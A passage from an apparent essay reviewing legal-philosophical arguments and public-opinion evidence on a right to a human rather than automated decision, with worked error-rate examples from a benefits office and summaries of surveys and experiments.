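The second premise has held up less well than the first. It was plausible when the European Commission defended its rule in 1990, but a language model can now read a claimant's letter, ask her about the dates and change the decision. A machine can therefore hear her in the sense of letting what she says affect the result. It probably can't understand what losing the money would be like for her, which was Pasquale's concern about the Nevada plan. The premise supports a right to a human only if hearing someone requires that understanding, and a claimant who only wants to correct her income doesn't need to be understood in this way.

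### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make an argument that doesn't depend on how well machines decide:

1. In a democracy, whoever judges others should be liable to be judged in turn.
2. A machine can't stand trial, lose its income or go to prison.
3. So a machine should not judge people, even if it would judge them better.

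A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that this gives her a reason to think that, with worse luck, she could be the one on trial, and that it makes her verdict a form of self-rule by citizens. They don't claim that the jury trial arose for this reason, but they count it among the best reasons to keep it. In their view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots can also be put on trial.

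Their argument is the purest form of the moral aversion to machine decisions. In a later article, they describe it as a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, disputes the first premise. He accepts that human judges should be liable to judgment, but he thinks this is a means to ends that AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end could be restraint, since a judge whom nobody could prosecute might be harsh with other people, while a machine has no comfortable position to protect. If restraint is the purpose, the premise applies only to humans, but if the purpose is for citizens to govern one another, even a perfectly restrained machine can't take a citizen's place.

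The premise also fits human decision-makers imperfectly. A clerk with a permanent job is unlikely ever to claim benefits, and a judge in her sixties will never be a juvenile defendant. The possibility that they could change places with the people they judge is mostly theoretical, and may not produce much fellow feeling. The argument is also much stronger for juries than for loans, because a bank employee who refuses an application isn't exercising self-rule on behalf of citizens. It therefore supports a much narrower right than the one in Article 22.

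Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Mercy goes to someone who has no claim to it. An office can program leniency, for example by cancelling all debts under 100 euros, but everyone covered by that rule is then entitled to its benefit.

Huq draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that nobody is entitled to mercy. He thinks it makes the hope for mercy a poor basis for a right. That doesn't follow, because people can have a right to a chance at something they have no right to receive. Someone who buys a lottery ticket has a right to be in the draw, though not to win. Similarly, a defendant might have a right to a judge who is capable of mercy without having a right to mercy itself. In the benefits office, such a right would help a person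 who must repay money she received by mistake, but a claimant who meets the conditions is owed the money and doesn't need mercy.

### Emotion and moral judgment

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They agree that people are biased, slow and impulsive, but think machines decide in a fundamentally different way, so their decisions can't be judged simply as better or worse versions of human ones.

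They themselves argue that decisions about people's welfare require emotion and moral judgment, which machines currently can't supply, so we should be much more sceptical about handing such decisions over. This argument supports caution rather than a right to a human decision. They also think that using machines shifts decisions towards whatever is easy to count. For example, a claimant's file may show that she left three jobs in one year, but not that she was caring for her dying father.

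The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to encourage a related shift in the courts, from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, to "codified justice". If they are right, automation can change which question an office asks as well as how it answers. For example, an office that used to consider whether a family was in hardship may start checking whether the family has missed two rent payments, because software can check that easily. Even if we knew that the software was wrong about missed payments in only 2% of cases, we would know little about how many families in hardship the office had refused.

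This is a serious problem for any comparison of error rates, but it isn't unique to machines, since an office could have its clerks apply the same rent test.

The weakest premise concerns what machines can't do. Solove and Matsumi hedge it themselves, writing that algorithms are "not yet prepared" for these considerations and might never be. A language model can take the dying father into account if the claimant mentions him, which weakens the complaint about countable data. Their point about emotion is harder to answer if the decision-maker must actually feel something. But if the decision only has to match what a compassionate person would decide, their concern is about the quality of the decision, and a better machine could satisfy it. Human emotion can also make decisions worse, because clerks feel contempt and impatience as well as sympathy.

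### Should it become a human right?

In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) examines how lawmakers and campaigners have justified adding new human rights to international law. He finds three elements in these justifications: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. He then applies these elements to the right to a human decision.

The argument for the right would be that new human rights win recognition when they have these three things, and that the right to a human decision has them and so is ready. Political support is the weakest part. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes a 2022 White House document according to which people should be able to opt out of automated systems "in favor of a human alternative", but only where appropriate. Since then the UK has loosened its version of Article 22, and Brazil had already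 removed the requirement for a human reviewer from its right to review.

Even if the right had full political support, the argument would establish less than it seems to. Shany calls his criteria mostly descriptive because they explain how people have justified new rights, not how they should. Governments might also agree on the right only because they fear errors.

### Huq's case against the right

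Huq makes the most thorough case against a general right. He considers state decisions that grant benefits or impose coercion, in areas with many similar cases and plenty of past data. He tests four possible justifications for such a right and rejects them all.

People design and train every program, so a right to a human decision can only add a human later, after the program has classified a particular person. Its defenders therefore have to explain why human judgment matters more then than at the design stage.

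Machines often make fewer mistakes than people at the same tasks. The machines' mistakes may fall more heavily on one ethnic group, which Huq regards as a serious problem. But giving the decision back to a clerk who makes more mistakes doesn't solve it, because the clerk's mistakes may be distributed just as unfairly.

Huq considers both the value of taking part for its own sake and whether a claimant could improve the decision by giving a human information the machine lacks. His example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

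Huq answers that we should count all the errors in a system, not just hers. A human reviewer will correct some mistakes and introduce others. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and nearly doubled in some places. Huq acknowledges that different sentences aren't necessarily wrong, but he also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them.

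The benefits office example shows when he is right. Suppose refused claimants can appeal to the clerk, who gets 6% of appeals wrong whether or not the machine's refusal was correct.

| | People wrongly refused | People wrongly paid | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| All 5,000 refused claimants appeal | 6 | 394 | 400 |
| 500 appeal, including 50 who were wrongly refused | 53 | 127 | 180 |

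If everyone appeals, the number of errors doubles, as Huq fears, but appeals reduce errors if more than 6% of those who appeal were wrongly refused. The figure among all refused claimants is 2%, so people with a good case must be about three times as common among those who appeal. Huq thinks this is unlikely, because wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. But it seems quite achievable if the office tells people why it refused them, since someone who sees a wrong income figure has a particular reason to appeal.

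The total also gives all errors equal weight. When everyone appeals, 94 fewer people are wrongly refused and 294 more are wrongly paid. This is an improvement if a wrongful refusal is more than about three times as bad as a wrongful payment. Criminal courts weigh errors in a similar way when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Huq replies that wrongful payments have victims too, because the money could have gone to someone in need.

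He adds that a claimant's reasons often can't matter in law. If the rule is a fixed income limit, an official who learns that a claimant had a difficult year has no power to raise the limit for her.

One argument for a right to a human decision is that the state may owe people reasons or individual judgment. Huq observes that officials often act without giving reasons, for example when a court declines to hear an appeal. A machine's decisions also have reasons, which people built in earlier. Human judgment relies on generalisations too, and few people object when the state requires everyone to wear a seatbelt on the basis of accident statistics.

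He does find one real difference when it comes to blame. Statistics may be good enough to predict what someone will do, but not to punish her for what she has done. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, in another room, can reasonably guess that it is blue now, but a friend looking at it has a different kind of evidence, because what she sees would change if the screen did. If the state fined people because most of their neighbours had cheated, the fine would be like the owner's guess, since it would not depend on what each person had done. An honest person would pay the same as a cheat, so the fine would deter nobody.

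Huq thinks the deterrence argument can't support an individual right, because deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's. This is unconvincing, since an honest person fined on statistics has a strong complaint of her own. But he is right that her complaint is about the evidence, because a human official who fined her on the same statistics would wrong her just as much.

Requiring human decisions might slow the use of state power, such as attacks by armed drones. It might also guard against automation bias, limit the power of large organisations or let the law develop case by case. Huq takes these concerns seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor tool for them, because it works only when scattered individuals happen to use it. Regular audits, for example, would be a more reliable check on automation bias.

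He tentatively concludes that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet normal industry standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality.

His argument is strong against a general right, but it leaves room for narrower ones. He tests each justification separately, although several partial reasons might together justify a right in a particular area, such as sentencing. He compares the right with audits and better data, but an agency may never pay for these, and a program that improves in three years would not help someone who needs housing now.

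### Does Huq concede the moral aversion?

Huq still would not let machines make decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", a category that could cover much of what people most want a human to decide.

Huq presents machines' inability to handle moral questions as a technical limit. Machine learning predicts well when there is enough data, but in 2020 he saw no reason to think that it could handle moral questions in the foreseeable future. Someone with a moral aversion would exclude machines even if they could answer such questions well. Huq leaves open what should happen if it becomes possible "to settle morals by machine", so he appears to concede nothing to that aversion.

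But it is unclear how anyone could tell whether this had happened. An office can check a prediction by waiting to see whether the borrower repays or the defendant returns to court. If a program decides that a family's hardship justifies cancelling a debt, no later event will show whether the decision was right. The office could compare the program's answers with those of thoughtful people, but that would make human judgment the standard. Huq's technical limit may therefore be more or less permanent, and in practice it would leave to humans some of the same decisions that a moral aversion would.

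This is at most a partial concession, because it gives people the authority to say what counts as a good answer but doesn't show that they must apply that standard in every case. For bail, a program can predict that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing his trial, but whether 20% is enough to keep him in jail is a moral question. A legislature could settle that question once and let a program apply the threshold to everyone. France's Constitutional Council accepted much the same arrangement for administrative decisions in 2018. Someone who thinks each defendant is owed a fresh human judgment would reject this arrangement, but Huq's article offers little support for that view.

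### A right to the machine

Cary Coglianese, an American professor of law and political science, agrees with Huq. In The Regulatory Review, he describes the goal as a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. He points out that some claimants now wait years for an official to decide, and that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool. Customers who have used the tool are apparently more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute.

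The eBay example shows that people can be content with an automated process, but the stakes are usually a refund. Coglianese's principle also depends heavily on what "better" means. In the benefits office, it favours the machine if "better" means fewer errors, but error rates aren't enough to decide the question if it means fairer treatment of unusual cases.

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention. She reasons that a worse human decision does avoidable harm. Since the law already requires people to take care and use safe methods, she argues, it should sometimes require them to use AI.

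Aviation is her best example. Planes may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on, so pilots have to give up control where mistakes would be most dangerous. She also supports clearing criminal records automatically, so that people who qualify don't have to apply. This example is especially relevant to benefits, because a machine could pay people who are entitled to money but never claim it.

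Lobel wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on six points: performance, access, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement and liability. The list is useful because it exposes the double standard of judging machines by their failures and humans by their intentions. But saying that one "outperforms" the other assumes that people agree on the aim. Everyone on a plane wants to avoid a collision, whereas people disagree about what a prison sentence is for, so it is much harder to say that a program passes better sentences.

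She also treats the wish for a human decision as largely irrational, citing experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. But people often accept a worse result for the sake of something else they value. A patient may choose to die at home, for example, even though a hospital might keep her alive longer. Choosing a human is irrational only if the patient is mistaken about the risks or has no good reason to value a human decision.

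A right that individuals can invoke also adds far fewer errors than a rule requiring human decisions for everyone. If 300 of the 10,000 claimants choose the clerk, he will make about 18 mistakes in their cases, while the machine would have made six. Respecting their choice may justify twelve extra errors, especially since many of them will hurt the people who chose the clerk. Lobel's argument is therefore stronger against a ban on machine decisions than against an option to refuse them.

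### When only some people get a human

In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque worries that elites can bypass AI and receive personal treatment instead, an unearned ability Lévesque calls "analog privilege." In one example, software flags poor families for possible child mistreatment when they use publicly funded mental health services, but misses richer families who pay a private therapist for the same condition.

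The most detailed case is Meta's "cross-check" programme, which gave prominent Facebook and Instagram users extra human review before the company removed their posts. In 2020 it covered fewer than 0.25% of active users. These users' posts could go through up to four levels of human review and stayed online during the review. When the footballer Neymar posted sexual images of someone without consent, people viewed the images more than 56 million times before Meta removed them.

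This supports a universal right if we assume that everyone should have what the powerful secure for themselves. But part of what these users got was leniency. Internal documents suggested that as many as 90% of the posts awaiting human review never received it, so many stayed up by default. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, reached a conclusion similar to Coglianese's: if Meta moderated everyone's posts more accurately, it wouldn't need a special programme to protect people's rights.

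A human decision is also a privilege only if humans are better than machines at the task, as Lévesque thinks they probably were at moderating posts. In the benefits office, a rich claimant who paid to have the clerk decide her case would triple her risk of a wrong decision, unless the clerk favoured her.

Lévesque's concern still matters for the design of any right to a human decision. If people must ask for a human, those with time, education and a lawyer will probably ask more often. A right meant to protect everyone could then give the well-off a second chance while leaving others with the automated decision.

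### The right to contest

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban take a middle position in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to audits and other checks on whole systems. Unlike Huq, they would therefore give Catherine Taylor a remedy of her own. But their proposal centres on a fair chance to challenge the result, not on a right to have a human make the decision.

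One argument for letting people challenge automated decisions is that any system makes mistakes and the person affected often has information the system lacks. Its weakest point is the assumption that a challenge will do more good than harm. Whether it does depends on who appeals and how well the reviewer decides.

A right to contest doesn't obviously require a human reviewer either. If all 5,000 refused claimants appealed to a second program that also errs in 2% of cases, independently of the first, only two people would still be wrongly refused and 198 would be wrongly paid. That makes 200 errors, half as many as with the clerk. However, two programs trained on the same records would often make the same mistakes, so real results would be worse. A clerk who can phone an employer may notice errors that both programs miss. This is a good practical reason to keep a human reviewer, but it would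 no longer apply if a program could make the same enquiries.

### A machine that explains and listens

An improved machine would still err in 2% of cases, but it would give every refused claimant accurate reasons for its decision, take her reply into account and change the decision if she is right. The table shows what each argument implies for a claimant who wants the clerk to decide.

| Argument | Original machine | Machine that explains and listens |
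|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Clerk, if being judged by a machine is itself degrading | The same |
| Being heard | Clerk, if he listens | Machine, unless she is owed a person's understanding |
| Role reversal | Clerk, if deciding on benefits counts as judging a citizen | The same |
| Emotion and moral judgment | Clerk for hardship, machine for fixed income limits | Much the same, but weaker if the machine handles hardship well |
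| Huq's calibrated machine | Machine, if its data and design are sound | Machine |
| Better decision | Machine, if fewer errors means better | Machine, more clearly |
| Lobel's automation rights | Machine, perhaps with no option to refuse it | The same |
| Right to contest | Either, if she can challenge the result | Either, if the review is independent enough |

The improvements address most of the argument from participation and much of the argument from moral judgment. They do not address role reversal or the strict form of the dignity argument. The argument from mercy also still applies, but only where the office has discretion to show it. These three are the arguments that express a moral aversion, and they fit a criminal trial much better than they fit a claim that depends on a fixed income limit.

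Someone who still prefers the clerk has to accept that if the clerk decides all the claims, about 200 more people each year will be refused money they are owed. She could reasonably accept extra errors in prison sentencing but not in benefits decisions, or accept a clerk who errs in 6% of cases but not one who errs in 30%. Her aversion would still be moral even though it wouldn't outweigh everything else, because she would be giving up some accuracy for the sake of a human decision.

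## What surveys show about support for a legal right to a human

Most people tell pollsters that they want a human involved in important decisions about them. In spring 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 American adults where they wanted a legal right to deal with a real person. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), 79% wanted it in medical and mental health care, 76% in legal proceedings, 74% in education and essential services, and 73% in government. The survey also found that 79% wanted this right when an AI "decides against you".

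Support crossed party lines and extended to the people who view AI most positively. Daily users of AI also wanted regulation, which surprised the researchers. Unfamiliarity with AI is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. But daily users see AI make mistakes, so we can't tell from their support whether they object on principle or expect errors.

### Talking to a person or being judged by one

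The Johns Hopkins researchers describe the demand as being for a right "to interact with another person, rather than an algorithm". This is a much weaker right than the right to be judged by a person. A bank could satisfy it by having an employee explain the program's refusal over the phone, even if she had no power to change it.

The question about an AI that "decides against you" comes closest to the right to human intervention in Article 22, but a respondent who says yes may want a conversation, an explanation or a new decision.

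People also support most of the other protections pollsters ask about. In the same survey, 75% wanted to know when they are dealing with an AI, and 73% wanted to stop AI from using people's faces and voices. Support for a right to a human was only slightly higher.

A right to opt out would go further than a right to talk to someone. Sacred Heart University (2025) found that 83.4% of respondents to a health care poll thought patients should be able to opt out of AI-driven care. But people who would accept the AI themselves can still support this option for others, so the figure doesn't measure how many would use it.

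### Who should make the final decision

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University, asked 5,154 American adults more directly who should decide, in an online survey between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI used at all. The sample wasn't random, although the researchers weighted it to match the population.

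For hiring, 34% of respondents would let AI assist but not make the final decision. They make up more than three-quarters of those who would give AI any role in hiring. Their position is roughly that of Article 22, which lets an employer use software if a person really considers each application.

People who want no AI at all want much more than the law requires. Only 26% would let AI assist with parole decisions, although the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score in sentencing. Someone who objects only to machines making decisions has little reason to stop a parole board from reading a program's report, while someone who thinks the report is unreliable has a very good reason. The demand to exclude AI altogether therefore fits distrust somewhat better than moral aversion, unless respondents think it wrong for a machine even to assess a prisoner, or expect the board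 to follow its assessment without question.

Support for strict regulation of AI seems to depend only loosely on confidence in it. By August 2026, 56% of Republicans but only 44% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, almost the reverse of late 2024. Yet 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation, which can mean many things besides requiring a human decision-maker.

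### When the machine is more accurate

Quinnipiac University's pollsters came closer to separating the two explanations. Between 19 and 23 March 2026 they telephoned a random sample of 1,397 American adults. They asked whom people would rely on to read medical scans "if it were proven" that an AI tool was more accurate than a human. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results:

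| | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and a human together | 81% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Human only | 14% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| AI only | 3% | 4% | 1% | 3% |

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees the 81% as a sign of how little people trust AI. But someone who cares only about accuracy could give the same answer, because the question said that the AI was better than a human, not that it was better than the two combined. Suppose the AI misses 5 of every 100 tumours and a doctor misses 10. If their mistakes are independent and either can raise the alarm, together they miss only one tumour in 200, though they will also cause more false alarms.

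The 14% who chose the human alone preferred the reader whom the pollsters had described as less accurate. Some may have a moral aversion, but others may not have believed the description, since 27% of respondents said they could hardly ever trust information from AI. Moral aversion could also be more common than 14%, because people who want a doctor to have the last word could have chosen the combination. Reading a scan is also a poor test case, since it involves much less judgment of a person than deciding on parole does.

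The same poll found that 80% would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. Europeans were much more accepting of similar functions in 2024, when 49% viewed the use of digital technologies to allocate tasks or manage schedules positively and 44% negatively. The polls covered different countries and dates, but they also used different wording. People may accept software that plans their shifts and still dislike having a machine as their boss, which would be closer to moral aversion than to a fear of bad schedules.

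### British answers about accuracy and explanation

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. Asked what would make them more comfortable, 65% chose procedures for appealing AI decisions. Appeals address the fear that a machine will make mistakes more directly than the belief that it shouldn't decide at all. But the survey option didn't specify who would hear the appeal, and many people probably imagined a human.

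The researchers then told participants that many AI systems are meant to decide faster and more accurately than people can, but that their decisions may not always be explainable. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 37% wanted humans to make the decisions. This 37% is one of the better measures of demand for a human decision, but it is still ambiguous. The full answer said that humans should always make the decisions "and be able to explain them", so it appealed to people who wanted reasons as well as to people who wanted a human. The introduction also said only that the systems were meant to be more accurate, so a sceptic could assume they weren't.

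The concerns people chose are mostly about the quality of decisions. For software that assesses loan applicants, 59% worried that it wouldn't account for individual differences, 57% that lenders would rely on it too much instead of professional judgment, and 54% about a lack of transparency. But 44% thought the software would be less likely to discriminate. The researchers built the answer lists around themes such as efficiency, accuracy, bias and accountability, so people who thought it simply wrong for a machine to decide may not have found an answer that fitted.

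In another British survey, the polling company Opinium asked more than 2,000 adults about AI in public services on behalf of Nesta, an innovation charity. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. That statement combines a conclusion with a reason for it, so someone who thinks AI is safe but should not decide who gets benefits could agree with only half of it.

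### Would Europeans support a ban?

Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) covers support for a ban on fully automated decision-making at work, rather than for the option of a human decision. Of 26,415 people interviewed across all 27 EU countries in April and May 2024, 74% considered it important to prohibit such decision-making, including 40% who considered it very important. The combined share ranged from 61% in Portugal to 85% in Austria and Luxembourg.

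This seems to be better evidence of a shared moral view than the American figures, because a ban also applies to people who would prefer the machine. But the interviewers asked how important various rules would be for "addressing risks and maximizing the benefits" of technology. That wording prompts people to think about risk, and nobody had to say whether automated decisions were wrong in themselves. The ban was also about as popular as the other four rules on the list, such as protecting workers' privacy, which received between 72% and 82%.

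General hostility to AI doesn't explain the support either. In Denmark, 86% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, the highest figure in the EU, yet 94% had a negative view of using digital technologies to fire workers automatically. Across the EU, 78% viewed automatic firing negatively, compared with 57% for selecting job applicants. People may object more to automatic firing because losing a job is a serious harm, or because they think a person should take responsibility for dismissing someone.

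The European Trade Union Confederation's *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive* cites the 74% in this survey as a reason for new legislation. The European Commission (2025), announcing the same results, emphasised that a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. That majority appears to be the 53% who agreed that robots and AI *can* be used to make accurate decisions there. Someone can believe the technology is capable of this and still want a manager to decide.

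### Few people knew they had the right

Many Europeans who want such a rule may not know that they already have one. In March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply, interviewers asked 27,524 people whether they had heard of six of its rights. According to Eurobarometer's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), 41% had heard of the right "to have a say when decisions are automated", the lowest figure of the six, compared with 65% for the right to access their data.

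In that survey, 8% also said they had already used the right to have a say. This figure is harder to believe, because it would mean tens of millions of people in the EU had done so. Some had probably complained to a company or asked for a human on the phone without invoking the GDPR. The question also didn't mention Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions.

These figures are old, and awareness may have risen since. But people often don't know about the systems either. In the 2024 British survey, only 24% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess whether someone will repay a loan, and only 18% of it being used to assess eligibility for benefits.

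People may also misunderstand how such systems work. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, based on focus groups commissioned by the UK's data protection regulator, reports that participants often thought of decisions as either human or fully automated. Much of the law concerns cases in between, such as a recruiter who reads only the top 100 of 1,000 ranked applications. People who ask for "a human decision" may not have considered whether this counts as one.

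### Costs that the questions leave out

The right to a human was easy to support in these surveys because none of the questions about it mentioned a longer wait, a higher price or more mistakes. Suppose 79% of the 10,000 people who claim from the benefits office each year insisted on the clerk, who errs in 6% of cases, while the rest accepted the machine, which errs in 2%. The office would make 516 mistakes, compared with 200 if everyone accepted the machine, and would need enough clerks to decide 7,900 claims. Many supporters of the right would probably accept the machine in practice, especially if they needed the money that week.

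Some surveys mention a drawback of regulating AI, but one that falls mainly on other people. The European Commission reports that, in a 2026 survey, 80% of Europeans wanted careful regulation to keep AI safe even if it constrains developers. The University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 American adults in summer 2025. Respondents found the argument that regulation may harm innovation fairly convincing, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals to regulate AI. Their support is therefore more than a reflex, though slower innovation would affect them less directly than waiting six weeks for a decision on their rent.

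### Questions that would separate aversion from distrust

A better survey would describe a benefits program that is accurate, fair and able to explain its decisions. It would also need to state that adding an official makes the results worse. Otherwise, respondents could choose the combination of program and official for the sake of accuracy, as they could in the Quinnipiac poll.

| Possible question | Concern about accuracy | Moral aversion |
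|---|---|---|
| The program errs in 2 of 100 cases, an official in 6, and the two together in 4. Who should decide? | The program | An official, or at least the two together |
| The program correctly approved your claim. Was it wrong that no person decided? | No | Yes |
| The program listens to your explanation and can change its decision. The official reads only your file. Who should decide? | Whoever makes fewer mistakes | The official |

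The last question matters because some people want a human mainly so that they will be heard. They would choose the program that takes their explanation into account over the official who doesn't, but someone who thinks only people should judge people would still choose the official.

Researchers would also have to ask whether respondents believed the error rates, or they might mistake distrust of the figures for a moral objection. They should ask "Is it wrong?" separately from "Which would you choose?", because a person who needs money urgently may choose the program while believing that the state owes her a human decision. Comparing answers at different waiting times would show how much delay people would accept to have a human decide.

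Even these questions would leave some answers hard to classify. Weimer (2026) reports in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* that three-quarters of Americans consider AI incapable of making ethical decisions. They may mean that it makes bad ones, in which case a better program could change their minds. But if they mean that nothing a machine produces could count as an ethical decision, evidence of accuracy won't persuade them, and their view is much closer to moral aversion. Researchers could follow up by asking what, if anything, a program would have to do before respondents would let it decide.

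## Whether people's judgments follow the lines the law draws

Experiments can separate motives that surveys cannot, because researchers can change one detail of a case and keep everything else the same. If Article 22 codifies a moral judgment that most people share, their opinion of a decision should fall sharply when no human really considers it, and they should mind this most when the decision is serious. Telling them that the program is accurate or explaining the result should not help much.

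### From full review to none

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared different amounts of human involvement in an experiment with 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read about three decisions: whether the police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, whom a school should admit, and where the government should place refugees so that they find work.

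The researchers wrote four versions of these stories and showed each participant only one. In the first, an official analysed the case without a program. In the second, he received a program's assessment and always added his own analysis. In the third, he usually relied on the program and analysed only some cases himself. In the fourth, the program decided and no one could override it. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), without learning how any case turned out.

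| Average fairness rating | Official alone | Program, and official always analyses | Program, and official sometimes analyses | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22, so the legal line runs between an official who always analyses the case and one who usually doesn't. Participants' average rating was 0.36 points lower when the official usually didn't analyse the case, and another 0.20 points lower when the official could not intervene.

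Participants rated the official who usually follows the program about as highly as the official who works alone, although Article 22 treats these procedures very differently. This doesn't show that the public will accept mere rubber-stamping, because participants knew that the first official sometimes did his own analysis, which many real rubber-stampers never do.

All of these differences are small compared with the standard deviation of the ratings, which the researchers put at about 1.55 points. Even the program alone received an average rating above the midpoint of 4. We wouldn't expect that if most people thought it wrong for a machine to decide, though a minority could still object strongly.

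Participants rated the program alone as less fair than the official alone, even though they thought the two were about equally accurate (4.83 for the program and 4.90 for the official, out of 7). The gap in fairness hardly changed when the researchers controlled for perceived accuracy, which is the experiment's best evidence for moral aversion. Perceived accuracy did explain much of the advantage of combining a program with full human analysis.

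However, the accuracy question was about the estimate of risk or success, not the final decision. Someone may trust a program's estimate that a pupil has a 70% chance of graduating and still expect it to handle her application badly because it can't make an exception for her. This person's objection would still be about the quality of the decision.

Police searches are the exception, since participants rated the officer and the program almost the same. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black officers. How much people want a human to decide seems to depend on who that human would be, but Article 22 doesn't distinguish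 between human decision-makers.

### Where officials have discretion

Germany and South Korea let public authorities fully automate a decision only if the authority has no discretion over it. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, found that people in the UK tended toward the opposite view in one case. They asked 2,143 residents to choose between pairs of systems for processing work visas or parking permits. The systems differed in several ways, including how much of the decision the algorithm made, how accurate it was, what an application cost and whether people could appeal.

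People preferred systems with more human involvement for visas, and for parking permits that depended on where the applicant lived. But when officials had wide discretion to judge an applicant's needs and caring duties, people preferred to limit human involvement to 25%. They may have feared that officials would unfairly favour some applicants.

This contradicts a study by Nagtegaal, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise. Public employees in that study considered human decisions fairer for complex tasks and algorithms fairer for simple ones, much as the German rule assumes. Perhaps officials trust official discretion more than applicants do. The experiments don't show that the public supports the line the German rule draws.

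Human involvement also mattered less than accuracy and cost in the British experiment. When people rated fairness instead of choosing a system, having humans make a high share of the decision raised ratings slightly for visas and made no detectable difference for parking. But the percentages may have confused people, because it isn't obvious what it means for an algorithm to make 75% of a decision. The percentages also don't match the test in Article 22, which is whether a person considered the case, not how much of the decision they made.

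### A gift card, a loan and a fine

Article 22 applies only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch tested whether people's preferences also depend on the stakes. They asked Americans on Mechanical Turk whether a human or an algorithm should decide one of four matters, and received 3,971 usable responses. The survey randomly assigned each person a human or algorithmic decision-maker, described the speed, cost and error rate of both, and then offered a chance to switch.

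| Decision | Serious enough for Article 22? | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop gift card | Almost certainly not | 56.4% |
| Bank loan | Yes, Recital 71 uses it as an example | 58.4% |
| Place in a clinical trial | Probably | 50.3% |
| Traffic fine of a few hundred dollars | Yes, a fine is a legal effect | 44.0% |

Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise. They call the loan an exception, since people were at least as willing to let an algorithm decide on their loan as on their free coffee. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, they add that such findings support risk-based rules like those the EU was then considering. But one exception in four cases is a lot, and loans are the standard example of what Article 22 is for.

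The figures could also mean that people want a human when someone accuses them, rather than whenever a decision is important. In the traffic story, a police officer accuses the driver of not stopping fully at a stop sign, and she thinks she stopped as most drivers do. The other three stories are about receiving something. This reading would fit the role-reversal argument for human judges.

The evidence on accusations is mixed as well. An early version of the survey included a criminal prosecution, and people's preference for a human was no stronger there than for the traffic fine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe a study by Araujo and colleagues in which people judged algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, as with a decision to bring criminal charges.

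### What it takes to change someone's mind

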